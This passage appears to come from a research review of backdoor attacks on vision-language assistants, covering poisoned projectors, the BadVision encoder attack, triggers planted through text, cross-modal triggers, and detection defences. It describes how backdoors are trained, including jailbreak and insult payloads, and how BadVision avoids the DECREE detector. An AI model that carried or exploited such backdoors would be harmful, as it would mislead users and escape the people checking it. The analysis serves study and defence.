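In the reverse experiment, *ProjLens* started with the original projector and added only the largest components of the poisoned update. Adding one component per matrix produced no refusals, while adding three per matrix produced the refusal for 75.4% of triggered images, compared with 91.8% for the full update. The paper's introduction gives a higher figure, 89.1%, without stating the number of components.

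This is stronger evidence than the removal results, because many kinds of damage could break a backdoor, but random changes are very unlikely to make a model write one particular refusal. Those six components take about 40,000 numbers to describe, while the projector has 21 million weights. *ProjLens* reports this experiment only for the refusal backdoor, so it's unknown whether the other three are as compact.

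The refusal backdoor needed the largest component of W₂, since removing that component restored normal answers. But the component was not sufficient for the backdoor, even together with its counterpart in W₁. The two experiments do not show whether these components serve only the backdoor or the task as well. Yang and colleagues' comparison with clean fine-tuning addresses that question.

### A shared direction

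*ProjLens* then examined how poisoning changed the visual tokens. It ran each image through the original and poisoned projectors and subtracted one set of 576 tokens from the other. Singular value decomposition of the difference gives the main direction in which the tokens moved and how far each token moved along it.

Tokens moved in almost the same direction for every image, with or without the trigger. On a scale where 100 means identical, the similarity of this direction between images was above 99 for three of the backdoors and about 91 to 95 for the refusal backdoor. The pattern of distances across tokens varied much more, with similarities between 33 and 46. Within an image, the distance a token moved had a correlation above 0.95 with the length of the encoder's vector for that square, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of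 its squared numbers.

Based on this, *ProjLens* proposes the Trojan Projection Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, poisoned training makes the projector push every visual token towards the attacker's output, and it pushes tokens further when the encoder's vectors are longer. The trigger changes the length of some vectors, and the resulting extra push activates the backdoor.

This invented example has three tokens of two numbers each. The shared direction is v = (0.6, 0.8), and the projector moves each token by 0.1 × the length of the encoder's vector × v.

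| Square | Length, clean image | Shift | Length, triggered image | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | (0.60, 0.80) | 10 | (0.60, 0.80) |
| 2 | 12 | (0.72, 0.96) | 12 | (0.72, 0.96) |
| 3 | 8 | (0.48, 0.64) | 40 | (2.40, 3.20) |
| **Total distance along v** | | **3.0** | | **6.2** |

Suppose the backbone refuses when the total distance exceeds 5. The clean image's total is 3.0, which is below this threshold. The trigger lengthens the third vector, which raises the total to 6.2, and the model refuses. In this account, the projector has no separate trigger detector and applies the same rule to both images.

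#### What supports the hypothesis

To interpret the shared direction, *ProjLens* compared it with the vectors that represent words in the backbone, a technique called the logit lens. It did this only for the refusal backdoor, where "given" and "nor" often ranked first, and "I" and "m" also ranked high. All of these except "nor" occur in the planted refusal, which begins "I'm sorry" and ends with "the given instruction".

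The attacker's output also became more probable on clean images, as the hypothesis predicts. For the refusal, the measure rose from 13.3% to 50.9%. This is an average probability per token, calculated as

P = exp( (1/n) × Σ log p(yₜ | image, question, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

where n is the number of tokens in the refusal and yₜ is the token at position t. It doesn't mean that the model was about to refuse half the time. If a refusal has 20 tokens with an average probability of 50.9%, the probability of the whole sentence is 0.509²⁰, or about one in 700,000. The average may also be high because the later words are easy to predict once "I'm sorry, but as an AI" is already in place. Still, only the projector had changed, so the increase must have come through the visual tokens.

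#### Which steps are correlational

The removal and rebuilding experiments intervened on the weights, but the evidence for the shared-direction mechanism is observational. *ProjLens* did not test whether adding the direction to a clean image's tokens makes the model refuse, or whether subtracting it from a triggered image's tokens stops the refusals. It also did not test whether lengthening the encoder's vectors for a clean image activates the backdoor without a trigger, as it should if the hypothesis is right.

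The correlation with length may not be specific to backdoors. Doubling the length of a vector doubles the length of its product with a matrix, so almost any change to the projector's weights will tend to move tokens further when their encoder vectors are longer. The offsets and the GELU function make this relationship inexact. Ordinary fine-tuning could also push all tokens in a common direction, for example towards shorter captions. Comparison with a projector trained without poisoned data would show how much of the pattern is normal.

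The evidence is weakest on whether the trigger changes the vectors' lengths in the required way. *ProjLens* gives no figure for this change, and its similarity scores offer little support. In the inserted-phrase experiment, the green patch was always in the same place. If it greatly lengthened the vectors there, triggered images should have been more alike in which tokens moved furthest. But the similarity among triggered images was 35.2, compared with 35.0 among clean images and 35.2 between the two groups. The scores don't measure the total size of the shift, so they could miss a trigger that lengthened all the vectors equally, but they should have shown a large effect from a patch in one place.

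The trigger might instead work through a smaller component of the shift. *ProjLens* concentrates on the largest component, which clean and triggered images share. As in the earlier two-by-two matrix example, a small component could respond to the trigger while the shared direction mostly reflects what the model learned about its task. The decoded refusal words are evidence against that explanation for at least one backdoor, but they don't rule out a trigger-specific component alongside the shared one.

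### Why this projector learned a backdoor and ImgTrojan's did not

The four backdoors in *ProjLens* disprove Tao and colleagues' general conclusion that a backdoor cannot form where visual tokens enter the backbone. A backdoor may still fail to form in the projector under ImgTrojan's own attack, which differed in several ways.

One difference is the payload, the text the model had to produce. ImgTrojan's "hypo" prompt has 29 words and the *ProjLens* refusal has 18, so length alone is not a convincing explanation. The more important difference is that *ProjLens* needed only the planted text, with no harmful answer afterwards.

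The kind of trigger probably matters most. A patch or painting style changes the encoder's vectors in similar ways across many images, so one small change to the projector can work for all of them, including images outside the training set. A shared shift that depended on vector length would not have been enough for ImgTrojan's 92 unrelated pictures, because it would also have affected thousands of clean pictures.

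The difficulty seems to reverse when the backbone is also trained. In *BackdoorVLM*, at a poison rate of about 1%, ImgTrojan-style whole-picture triggers in LLaVA produced a planted refusal 99.9% of the time and a jailbreak 99.7% of the time, whereas the small noise square failed at the same poison rate. This suggests that a model with a trainable backbone can easily memorise particular pictures, but it doesn't show how well a projector could do so alone.

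The tenfold difference in poison rate may also have mattered, although a low rate does not always prevent an attack through the connecting layers. *VL-Trojan* (2024) reports a success rate above 80% in OpenFlamingo with 23 poisoned examples, a rate of 0.1%. But its trigger combined an image pattern with text, and *BackdoorVLM* found that the text part of such triggers often dominates. The result is therefore weak evidence of how many examples a purely visual trigger needs.

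Finally, ImgTrojan used LoRA and *ProjLens* did not. LoRA restricts each weight update to a limited number of components, but three components per matrix were enough to rebuild most of the refusal backdoor, so this restriction alone probably does not explain ImgTrojan's failure. ImgTrojan does not specify whether its projector-only run applied LoRA to the projector.

None of these studies varies the four factors one at a time in LLaVA's projector. Lyu and colleagues varied the poison rate separately, from 5% to 30%, and found little effect on attack success, but they used a Q-Former and did not test 1%. The component test in *BackdoorVLM* used the same trigger, target and poison rate for every component, so it cannot compare shared patterns with memorised pictures. Training the projector with the *ProjLens* method on ImgTrojan's 92 pictures, and separately on a green patch at a 1% poison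 rate, would test the two most plausible explanations.

### Does the projector learn triggers best?

*FreqDoor* (Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan, 2026) goes further, claiming that the projector can detect a trigger more accurately than the encoder or the backbone, and that the trigger's signal would fade among the backbone's billions of weights. If so, attackers would have a reason beyond convenience and stealth to choose the projector.

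The *ProjLens* attack uses a Fourier transform, which represents an image as a sum of waves with different strengths and positions. The attacker mixes some of the wave strengths from a second picture into the original but leaves the positions unchanged, so the image keeps its visible structure. There were 60 clean examples for every 40 poisoned ones, a poison rate of 67% by the *ProjLens* definition. With only the projector or Q-Former trained, the attack succeeded on 98.4% to 99.8% of images from Flickr8k, a captioning dataset, across BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and a version of LLaVA. On COCO, another captioning dataset, the success rates were 89.3%, 83.6% and 54.5% respectively.

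These experiments do not test the claim about which component learns the trigger best, because Prodhan and colleagues never trained the encoder or backbone for comparison. Their two ablations kept the trained model fixed and changed only the trigger at test time. One varied how strongly the second picture was mixed in, and the other varied which frequencies it affected. Low frequencies, which carry broad areas of light and dark, activated the backdoor 50% to 56% of the time, while middle and high frequencies did so at most 4% of the time.

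The *BackdoorVLM* results make the claim doubtful. Training only the encoder or only the backbone on that paper's noise-square trigger gave success rates above 99%, so the backbone's size did not prevent it from learning that trigger. A frequency trigger might behave differently, but no one has trained each component on it separately. Prodhan and colleagues also give a simpler reason for choosing the projector, which is that it takes less time and computing power to train.

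## BadVision: a backdoor planted in the vision encoder alone

An attacker who poisons the vision encoder doesn't need to know anything about the assistant that will use it. The developers of LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 took public encoders and kept them frozen while training the other parts, so a poisoned encoder would have passed into those assistants unchanged. Liu and Zhang (2025) describe such an attack, BadVision, in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*. When the user's image contains the trigger, the assistant instead describes a picture the attacker chose.

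### How the attack works

Let f₀ be the official encoder and f the poisoned one. Let x be an ordinary image, T(x) the same image with the trigger, and t the attacker's chosen picture. Training pushes the encoder towards two goals:

f(T(x)) ≈ f₀(t)

f(x) ≈ f₀(x)

The encoder's output is all that the projector and backbone receive from the image. If the attack met its first goal exactly, this output would be the same for a triggered photograph as for the attacker's picture, and the assistant would answer any question as if it had been shown the attacker's picture. Meeting the second goal exactly would leave the assistant's handling of clean images unchanged.

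Neither goal involves text. Liu and Zhang trained the encoder on 5,000 images without captions, questions or a language model. This is the main difference from the projector attacks, in which the training signal came from the probability that a particular backbone would write a particular sentence.

The trigger is a single faint noise pattern that works on any image and changes each pixel value by at most 8 on a 0–255 scale. Liu and Zhang fit the pattern to the official encoder before they change any weights, so it already moves the features part of the way towards the target, and training has less to change. Some of the attack's effect therefore comes from the trigger rather than the weights, which complicates any test that restores the official encoder.

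### Attack success and clean performance

Liu and Zhang separately poisoned LLaVA-1.5's CLIP encoder and EVA ViT-G/14, a larger encoder that MiniGPT-4 uses. They measured the attack's success on 10,000 images from five datasets. The target was a picture of a cat lying on a carpet, and an attack succeeded if the assistant's caption contained the target's main concept.

The table also covers BadEncoder, an attack that Jia, Liu and Gong designed in 2022 for image classifiers, and a control that uses only noise to attack the official encoder. Similarity is cosine similarity on COCO images, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Success rates are given as the range across the five datasets.

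| Encoder | Attack | Triggered image's similarity to target | Clean image's similarity to official output | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 0.286 | – | – |
| | Noise alone | 0.548 | – | 10–53 |
| | BadEncoder | 0.588 | 0.550 | 0–4 |
| | BadVision | 0.850 | 0.952 | 100 |
| EVA | None | 0.506 | – | – |
| | Noise alone | 0.542 | – | 0–3 |
| | BadEncoder | 0.722 | 0.878 | 99–100 |
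| | BadVision | 0.759 | 0.881 | 98–99 |

BadVision worked almost every time on both encoders, EVA and CLIP. Changing the encoder was clearly necessary on EVA, where noise alone did almost nothing. On CLIP, noise alone succeeded on up to half the images in one dataset, so changing the weights made it possible to exploit an existing weakness reliably.

The assistant also answers questions about the attacker's picture instead of the real one. In one example, the real image shows vehicles stopped at a red light, and the attacker's picture shows an open road lined with trees. When asked whether it is safe to keep driving, the backdoored LLaVA-1.5-13B answers yes and describes the trees, which is a sound answer for the picture its backbone received.

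The benchmark scores fit this explanation. On triggered images, LLaVA's F1 score on the POPE object test fell from about 85 to 1.2, which means the model almost never correctly confirmed an object that was in the user's image. This is expected if it was answering about a different picture. Accuracy on general questions fell less, from 78.5% to 35.1% on VQAv2, partly because many questions have yes-or-no answers. The model got 54% of those right, close to chance, compared with 14.7% of open-ended questions.

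Liu and Zhang also built a version without a target picture. It only pushes a triggered image's features away from their usual values. With this version, VQAv2 accuracy fell to 0.5%, and LLaVA's answers included fragments such as "The word or phrase." The unchanged backbone evidently writes fluently about the wrong picture only when the features resemble those of a real picture.

On clean images, LLaVA with the BadVision encoder lost at most 0.6 points on question answering and POPE. Its caption scores fell more, with CIDEr dropping from 91.2 to 86.6 on COCO and by similar amounts on two other datasets. Liu and Zhang give an average loss of 1.4 points over eight benchmarks, although the individual scores they report give 1.8. MiniGPT-4's caption scores fell by 3.4 to 6.9 points, while its accuracy on the two question-answering sets rose.

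### Why BadEncoder failed on CLIP

BadEncoder also trains an encoder to give triggered images the features of a target, but its trigger is a plain white square. BadEncoder matched BadVision on EVA but failed on CLIP. Liu and Zhang suggest that CLIP, the smaller network, may lack the capacity to learn the backdoor while keeping its normal function.

An ablation in the BadVision paper makes that explanation doubtful. When CLIP was trained with a simplified BadVision that had no fitted trigger, its clean features kept a similarity of 0.955 to the official ones, while similarity to the target rose to 0.658. CLIP can therefore learn at least a partial backdoor without losing its normal function. BadEncoder, by contrast, broke the encoder altogether. LLaVA's caption score on clean COCO images fell from 91.2 to 3.5, and its POPE score fell to zero. BadEncoder's 2% average success rate therefore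 looks more like a failed training run than evidence that CLIP resists this kind of attack. Different settings might have made it work.

### One poisoned encoder under two assistants

Liu and Zhang tested the same poisoned CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.5-13B. With no further training, the attack succeeded on all 2,000 triggered COCO images in both models, and no clean image activated the backdoor. The models have different projectors and backbones, so the backdoor did not depend on the particular weights of either component.

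The test is still narrow, because both assistants belong to one family and share a training method. MiniGPT-4 does not broaden it, because its encoder was a different network that Liu and Zhang poisoned separately. They also did not report training a new projector on top of a poisoned encoder, as a developer who downloaded one would do. The attack should still work in that case, because the new projector would learn to translate features close to the official encoder's, including features like those of the attacker's picture.

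For comparison, the BadVision paper adapted ImgTrojan to produce a fixed caption about a cat in response to a patch. This attack trains the projector and backbone, so it had to be repeated for each assistant. It succeeded 86.3% of the time on the 7B model and 65.7% on the 13B.

### Detecting the encoder or the triggered image

DECREE, the detector that Liu and Zhang used, can test an encoder without information about the attacker's target. It searches for a small change that gives many different images nearly the same features. If a very small change is enough, the encoder is probably backdoored. DECREE measures the change as a fraction of the largest possible one and flags the encoder as suspicious if that fraction is below 0.1.

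DECREE detected BadEncoder on both encoders but missed BadVision, which scored 0.220 on CLIP, close to the official CLIP encoder's 0.223, and 0.498 on EVA. BadVision evades detection because of a third training goal, which keeps the encoder's response to other noise patterns close to the official encoder's. When Liu and Zhang removed this goal, the score fell to 0.051, and DECREE would have detected the attack. The goal isn't enough by itself, however, because the score was still only 0.072 with the goal but without the fitted trigger.

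Further training on clean data did not remove the backdoor either. After three passes through 30,000 clean Flickr images, BadVision still succeeded about 94% of the time.

A defender can instead check each image as it arrives. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers an image square by square in random order and records how the encoder's output changes. The output changes gradually for a clean image, but for an image with a trigger it barely changes at first, because the trigger dominates it, and then jumps once the covering disables the trigger.

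This method caught 97% of BadVision images, while two earlier detectors, PatchProcessing and DeDe, caught 41% and 7%. But it also flagged 23.8% of clean images. Since 5% of the test images carried a trigger, fewer than one in five flagged images was an attack. Rejecting every flagged image lowered BadVision's success rate from 99% to 3%, but also lowered LLaVA's caption score from 85.3 to 68.7.

Cleaning images before they reach the encoder was less effective. With SampDetox, which adds noise to an image and then removes it, the attack still succeeded 44% of the time. Liu and Zhang acknowledge that ordinary image processing, such as what happens when a picture spreads online, may destroy their trigger.

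### What a poisoned encoder can make the backbone write

BadVision controls which picture the assistant describes, but the backbone determines the wording. MiniGPT-4's captions for the cat picture varied from image to image, and one added a collar. BadVision cannot make the model produce an exact refusal or a fixed advertising slogan, because its training never involves the backbone, which generates the text. *BackdoorVLM* therefore tests the method only on making the model describe the wrong picture.

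The benchmark's encoder-only training shows that an encoder can store a backdoor that produces exact words. In those runs, the encoder learned through a frozen projector and backbone, with the usual loss on the attacker's text. The table gives attack success rates in percent for LLaVA-1.5, with a noise patch as the trigger, a poison rate of 5% and no LoRA.

| Planted behaviour | Encoder only | Backbone only | Projector and backbone | All three |
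|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.3 | 99.9 |
| Fixed phrase after the normal answer | 86.8 | 91.6 | 95.5 | 100.0 |
| Jailbreak | 97.1 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 99.7 |
| "Banana" in place of "car" | 41.4 | 64.0 | 64.8 | 77.1 |
| Description of the *Mona Lisa* | 85.6 | 45.7 | 59.5 | 98.4 |

Changing only the vision encoder, which never handles words, made an unmodified backbone write the whole 18-word refusal almost every time. The backbone could already write refusals, and the encoder learned to produce visual tokens that make it do so, much as a typed instruction would.

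The jailbreak result is more surprising. By this benchmark's measure, the original LLaVA complied with 35.6% of the harmful requests without the trigger. After encoder-only training, it complied with 0.6% of them without the trigger and 97.1% with it. The training data included refusals for harmful requests on clean images, so the encoder also learned part of that safety behaviour. The encoder doesn't receive the text of the request, so it may have learned to recognise the kind of picture that accompanies harmful requests, or to produce tokens that make the backbone more likely to refuse when the text is harmful. The model still scored 75.8 on ordinary questions, compared with 76.7 before fine-tuning, so it was not refusing everything.

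The encoder processes the image without seeing the question, so its output for a given image is the same whatever the user asks. A backdoor in the encoder alone therefore can't respond to a trigger phrase in the text, or change the answer to one question while leaving the features intact for another. Any dependence on the question has to come from the backbone. This may be why replacing "car" with "banana" worked only 41.4% of the time, since the attack has to change one word and leave the rest of the answer alone. But training the backbone alone, which does see the question, raised the rate only to 64.0%, so the encoder's lack of access to the question is probably not the whole explanation.

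In the last row, training the encoder alone worked almost twice as often as training the backbone alone. This seems to suggest that the encoder is the natural place for a backdoor that shows the model the wrong picture, but the difference may depend largely on the training settings. When *BackdoorVLM* trained the projector and backbone with LoRA instead, the success rate rose from 59.5% to 93.6%.

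A backdoor that produces exact words probably transfers less well to other assistants than BadVision does. An encoder trained to make one backbone write a given refusal learns visual tokens suited to that backbone and its projector, and the same tokens may produce different output in another assistant. BadVision imitates the features of a real picture, which any assistant built for that encoder should be able to interpret. No one has reported testing this by moving one of the benchmark's poisoned encoders to a second assistant.

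#### BadVision's lower score in the benchmark

BadVision succeeded only 52.7% of the time in *BackdoorVLM*, compared with 100% in Liu and Zhang's tests on the same encoder. The backdoored model still performed about as well as the original on clean inputs, so the encoder had not broken down. *BackdoorVLM* attributes the lower success rate to the method's inability to use the language model when implanting the backdoor.

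The trigger and the scoring may matter as much. *BackdoorVLM* describes using one image trigger for all the methods in this comparison. If that included BadVision, the attack lost its fitted noise pattern, and in Liu and Zhang's ablation an unfitted trigger left the features much farther from the target. The benchmark also uses varied questions and requires the answer to mention the target's main concept, whereas Liu and Zhang ask for a caption. An assistant that receives the features of the *Mona Lisa* might answer "No" to a question about a bus, which the benchmark would count as a failed attack.

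### Inside a backdoored CLIP

Knowing that the encoder is poisoned still leaves some 300 million weights to search. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP*, looked for the parts of the network that carry the trigger's effect. Each of CLIP's transformer layers contains several attention heads and a feed-forward block (also called an MLP), which processes each position separately. Every head and block adds its output to a running total. One can therefore write the final representation of an image, apart from its starting value, as

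representation = Σ (outputs of attention heads) + Σ (outputs of feed-forward blocks)

with both sums running over all the layers. Comparing these terms in backdoored models shows which parts the attack affects.

Small patch triggers mainly affected attention heads, concentrated in the last layer. Triggers made of faint changes across the whole image mainly affected feed-forward blocks in several of the late layers. Even in the last layer, some attention heads kept their usual specialities, such as colour or location.

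He and colleagues then repaired the outputs of affected heads while the model was running, or rejected images that affected too many heads, and report that both defences worked. The repair's success is evidence that the backdoor's effect passes through those heads, though the altered weights may be elsewhere. The sum measures only what each component writes directly into the final representation, so if an early layer detected the trigger and a late head acted on that signal, the effect would be attributed to the late head.

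*Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) found a similar pattern with a different method. It fine-tuned two classifiers built on CLIP ViT-L/14, one on clean data and one on data poisoned with a patch, and used the TEXTSPAN algorithm to describe in words what each attention head responds to. When the patch was present, these descriptions stayed much the same in the clean model but changed in the backdoored model, mostly in the later layers.

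Both analyses concern CLIP as a classifier, and their results may not apply to an assistant. A classifier uses one vector to summarise the image, usually several hundred numbers, while LLaVA uses the vectors for all 576 squares, about 590,000 numbers. LLaVA-1.5's standard configuration also takes those vectors from CLIP's second-to-last layer, so a change confined to the last layer's heads would not reach the projector. When *BackdoorVLM* planted a patch backdoor by training LLaVA's encoder, the changes that mattered must have been in earlier layers.

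Liu and Zhang provide some direct evidence that the two uses differ. They took two attacks designed for CLIP's classification and image-text matching, applied them to smaller CLIP encoders, and measured whether triggered images came to resemble a chosen target picture. Similarity rose by at most about 0.03. *Beyond Native Success* (2026), an audit of CLIP backdoors, raises the broader concern that researchers usually test a backdoor through the output it was designed to corrupt, while a deployed system may use a different one.

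No one has published this kind of breakdown for a BadVision encoder. BadVision's trigger covers the whole image, so we would expect changes in the feed-forward blocks of several late layers, based on the classifier results.

### Putting the official encoder back

If an attacker changed only the encoder, replacing it with the official version must remove the backdoor. The same is true of restoring the projector after a projector-only attack. Restoring only some of the encoder's layers would be more informative.

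With BadVision, though, the attack might still sometimes succeed after the poisoned encoder is swapped for the official one. The trigger was fitted to the official encoder, and comparable noise made LLaVA with its official CLIP encoder describe the attacker's picture 10% to 53% of the time. A similar success rate after the swap would reflect the official encoder's own vulnerability to the noise rather than a backdoor surviving in the projector or backbone. To distinguish the two, the experimenter would need to test the same trigger on an assistant that had never contained the poisoned encoder. The swap should remove nearly all of the effect on EVA, where noise alone succeeded at most 3% of the time, and in the *BackdoorVLM* models, whose noise patch was not fitted to any encoder.

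Neither Liu and Zhang nor *BackdoorVLM* reports this swap. Researchers have swapped components in a poisoned speech model, but the closest result for a vision encoder comes from Yang and colleagues. They removed a few directions from a BadVision encoder's weight update, which cut attack success from 96.9% to 6.8%, compared with a false-alarm rate of 2.7% on clean images.

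## Backdoors planted through one kind of input and triggered by another

The attacks described so far used images both to poison the model and to activate the backdoor, so it was natural to look for the backdoor along the path an image takes through the model. Two studies from 2026 describe attacks that use different kinds of input for these two steps. In one, the poisoned training data contained only text, yet an altered image can activate the backdoor. In the other, the attacker poisons a projector with one kind of input, such as a sound clip, and activates the backdoor with another, such as a photograph.

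### A text backdoor that an image can activate

*Under the Skin* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts with models that already contain a text backdoor. A word such as "BadMagic" in the prompt makes the model refuse a request or insult the user. The attacker then leaves the trigger word out of the prompt and alters the image instead.

The idea relies on the backbone receiving visual tokens and word embeddings in one sequence. If some part of an image produced a visual token identical to the embedding of "BadMagic", the backbone would receive the same vector as if the user had typed the word, but at a different position.

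An attacker might want to plant a backdoor through text and trigger it with an image because text backdoors are easier to plant and image triggers are harder to notice than a strange word in a prompt. In *BackdoorVLM*, text triggers worked almost 100% of the time for every model and target at a poison rate of about 1%, while image triggers were less reliable.

#### Which weights the poisoning changed

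The study covers 13 models with 1 to 14 billion weights, from the LLaVA-1.6, InternVL-3, Qwen-VL and Gemma-3 families. For each backdoor, the training data consisted of 200 clean prompts and a copy of each with the trigger added. LoRA modules were available throughout the model, but the data contained no images, so nothing passed through the encoder or the projector during training. Their weight updates were therefore zero, and all the changes were in the language backbone.

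The backdoors also worked without an image. Typing the trigger produced the planted refusal or insult at least 96.5% of the time in each of the 13 models.

#### Inserting the trigger among the visual tokens

*Under the Skin* obtains most of its success rates by replacing 10% of the visual tokens inside the model with the trigger's word embeddings, not by altering images. This tests whether the backbone responds to the trigger among visual tokens, but not whether any image could produce the trigger there.

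In the more realistic version of this test, the models received photographs from COCO with the prompt "Describe the image." There were eight backdoors per model, four that produced refusals and four that produced insults, for a total of 104. In 40 of the 104 cases, the poisoned model produced the attacker's output for more than 5% of photographs even without a trigger. InternVL-3 14B did so for every photograph with six of its eight backdoors. The text-only training probably explains this, since the models had never learned to keep the backdoor inactive when an image was present.

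The table leaves those cases out. It covers the 55 backdoors for which the typed trigger worked at least 95% of the time and the attacker's output appeared at most 5% of the time without the trigger. The counts are calculated from the paper's published rates.

| Text trigger | Backdoors | Inserted trigger worked at least half the time | Inserted trigger worked at most 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
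| "BadMagic" | 12 | 9 | 1 |
| "OpenAI" | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| "BadMagic", "OpenAI" and "2024" together | 16 | 5 | 8 |
| "Discussing 2024", always at the start | 18 | 3 | 13 |

Some backbones respond to a trigger word in the image's part of the sequence. A single "BadMagic" inserted there made Gemma-3 4B refuse 99% of the time. But nearly half of these backdoors hardly responded.

The paper's explanation is that a backdoor depends on the content of the trigger's vectors and hardly at all on their position. The last row of the table suggests that position matters, because "Discussing 2024" always came first in the poisoned prompts and transferred worst. This trigger also has two words, so their order may matter too.

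Results for one backdoor in LLaVA-1.6-Mistral conflict with the explanation more directly. The typed trigger alone produced a refusal every time, but when the same trigger was also inserted among the visual tokens, the model refused only 3% of the time. If the backdoor needed only the trigger's vectors somewhere in the sequence, adding more of them could not have stopped it.

The paper's headline result is an increase of up to 330% in attack success. This figure appears to come from a Gemma-3 4B backdoor whose typed trigger worked only 18.5% of the time, compared with 80% for ten inserted copies, so the gain is large mainly because the original backdoor was weak.

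In Llama-3.2 11B, by contrast, the backbone takes in image features through separate attention layers, so they never join the text sequence. Inserting the trigger among those features had no effect, no matter how many of them the experimenters replaced, although three of the eight typed triggers worked every time in the same test. These results fit the idea that the attack depends on image features and text sharing a sequence, but they come from only one model.

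#### What altered images achieved

The experimenters tested two ways of changing an image's actual pixels on eight of the poisoned models, with 100 photographs each. Direct optimisation changes the pixels to make the whole model produce the attacker's output. The method in *Under the Skin* changes them only to make the visual tokens resemble the trigger's word embeddings, without using the output. The last column gives the success rate of the inserted vectors for the same backdoor.

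| Model and planted output | Direct optimisation, images that worked | Aimed at the trigger, images that worked | Inserted vectors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B, insult | None | None | 100 |
| Gemma-3 4B, refusal | None | 4 | 100 |
| InternVL-3 1B, insult | 71 | 48 | 68.5 |
| InternVL-3 2B, refusal | 24 | 83 | 89.5 |
| InternVL-3 8B, refusal | None | 4 | 65 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral 7B, insult | None | None | 100 |
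| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna 7B, insult | None | None | 79 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna 13B, refusal | 100 | 100 | 83 |

The paper counts this as success on five models, compared with three for direct optimisation, but on two of the five only 4 images out of 100 worked. The clearer advantage is that aiming at the trigger takes less computation, because it only requires calculations through the encoder and projector. On the 13-billion-weight LLaVA, each step took about 1/22 of the computation needed for direct optimisation.

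On Gemma-3 4B and LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, the inserted vectors worked every time and the altered images almost never did. Those backbones would have responded to the trigger, but the image pathway didn't deliver it. This is because visual tokens and word embeddings are very different vectors, even though they enter the same sequence. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) compared 10,000 visual tokens from each of three LLaVA-style models with that model's word embeddings and found them nearly perpendicular. In *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025), most parts of an image had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with even the closest word embedding. *LatentLens* (2026) found that visual tokens often had norms 10 to 100 times as large as those of text tokens.

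The paper's proof that an image trigger exists assumes that the encoder and projector can be run in reverse, from a word embedding back to an image. The paper acknowledges that this is usually impractical to compute, but often it is also impossible because no image produces exactly that embedding. LLaVA-1.5's projector, for example, expands 1,024 numbers to 4,096, so it can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible vectors of 4,096 numbers, and a given word embedding is almost certainly not among them.

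However, an exact match may not be necessary. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* also found that at the backbone's output, visual tokens often correspond to words that describe their part of the image. The backbone evidently converts them into this form, so an image might produce the trigger's representation in later layers without matching the trigger's embedding at the backbone's input. That could explain the successes on InternVL-3, but no one has tested it.

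The paper gives no numerical limit on how much the images changed. It describes the changes to one photograph as nearly imperceptible, but that example was chosen because the difference between the two methods was especially clear. For most of the other backdoors, the two methods changed the images by similar amounts.

#### The missing test on a clean model

An altered image can make a model write a sentence chosen by an attacker even if the model contains no backdoor. In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) made small image changes that steered an unpoisoned LLaVA more than 80% of the time in every type of attack they tried, including forcing a chosen output. In *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (2025), changes of at most 4 on the 0–255 pixel scale made LLaVA perform the attacker's task instead of the user's at least 66.9% of the time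 in one experiment. When the user asked the question the image was prepared for, *Attention Hijacking* (2026) made InternVL-2.5 output up to 60 unrelated words more than 90% of the time, which is harder than forcing a one-sentence refusal.

*Test-Time Backdoor Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) gave a model backdoor-like behaviour by adding a single pattern to many different images, without changing the model's training data.

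To show that an image activates the planted backdoor, an experimenter has to run the same optimisation on the same model before poisoning. *Under the Skin* reports no such run. Its "no trigger" results come from giving the poisoned models unaltered images, so they measure how often the backdoor activates without a trigger, not how easily an optimised image can steer a clean model.

The control matters most for direct optimisation, which might work just as well on a clean model. This objection applies less to the method that aims at the trigger, because a clean model would not be expected to respond with an insult even if an image reproduced "BadMagic" perfectly. The best evidence for a link to the backdoor is InternVL-3 2B, where aiming at the trigger worked on 83 images and aiming at the output worked on only 24. Even there, some of the difference might come from one search being easier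 than the other.

The experiments with inserted vectors also lack a control. Replacing a tenth of the visual tokens damages the image, and that damage might itself cause a refusal. Inserting the embeddings of an unrelated word would have shown how often this happens.

### One poisoned projector and three kinds of input

The second study, *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), also places the backdoor in the projector. The trigger in *ProjLens* was an ordinary visual pattern, but here it is a region of the projector's output space that images, sounds and text can all reach.

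Their main test model, PandaGPT, uses the ImageBind encoder, which handles six kinds of input. A projector passes the encoder's output to a Vicuna backbone. They also tested NExT-GPT, whose backbone was fine-tuned differently, and ChatBridge, whose projector uses learned queries, much like a Q-Former.

The attacker freezes the encoder and backbone and trains the projector on a single sample, 49 variants of it and 450 clean examples. If the sample is an image, the variants are crops, flips, blurs and colour changes. All 50 poisoned examples have the target output "This is a backdoor". Extra loss terms keep the projector's weights, and its output on clean examples, close to those of the original projector.

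After training, the 50 examples produce similar vectors that together define a small region. The attacker alters each new input so that its projected vectors fall inside this region, and the backbone then outputs the phrase. The attack uses no fixed patch or noise pattern.

The table gives the share of altered inputs that produced the complete phrase, in percent, at the largest changes tested.

| Model | Input used for poisoning | Activated by image | Activated by audio | Activated by text |
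|---|---|---|---|---|
| PandaGPT | Image | 99.5 | 99.2 | 99.4 |
| | Audio | 74.5 | 99.8 | 98.5 |
| | Text | 92.5 | 95.0 | 99.7 |
| NExT-GPT | Image | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| | Audio | 96.0 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| | Text | 99.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| ChatBridge | Image | 100.0 | 61.0 | – |
| | Audio | 89.0 | 100.0 | – |

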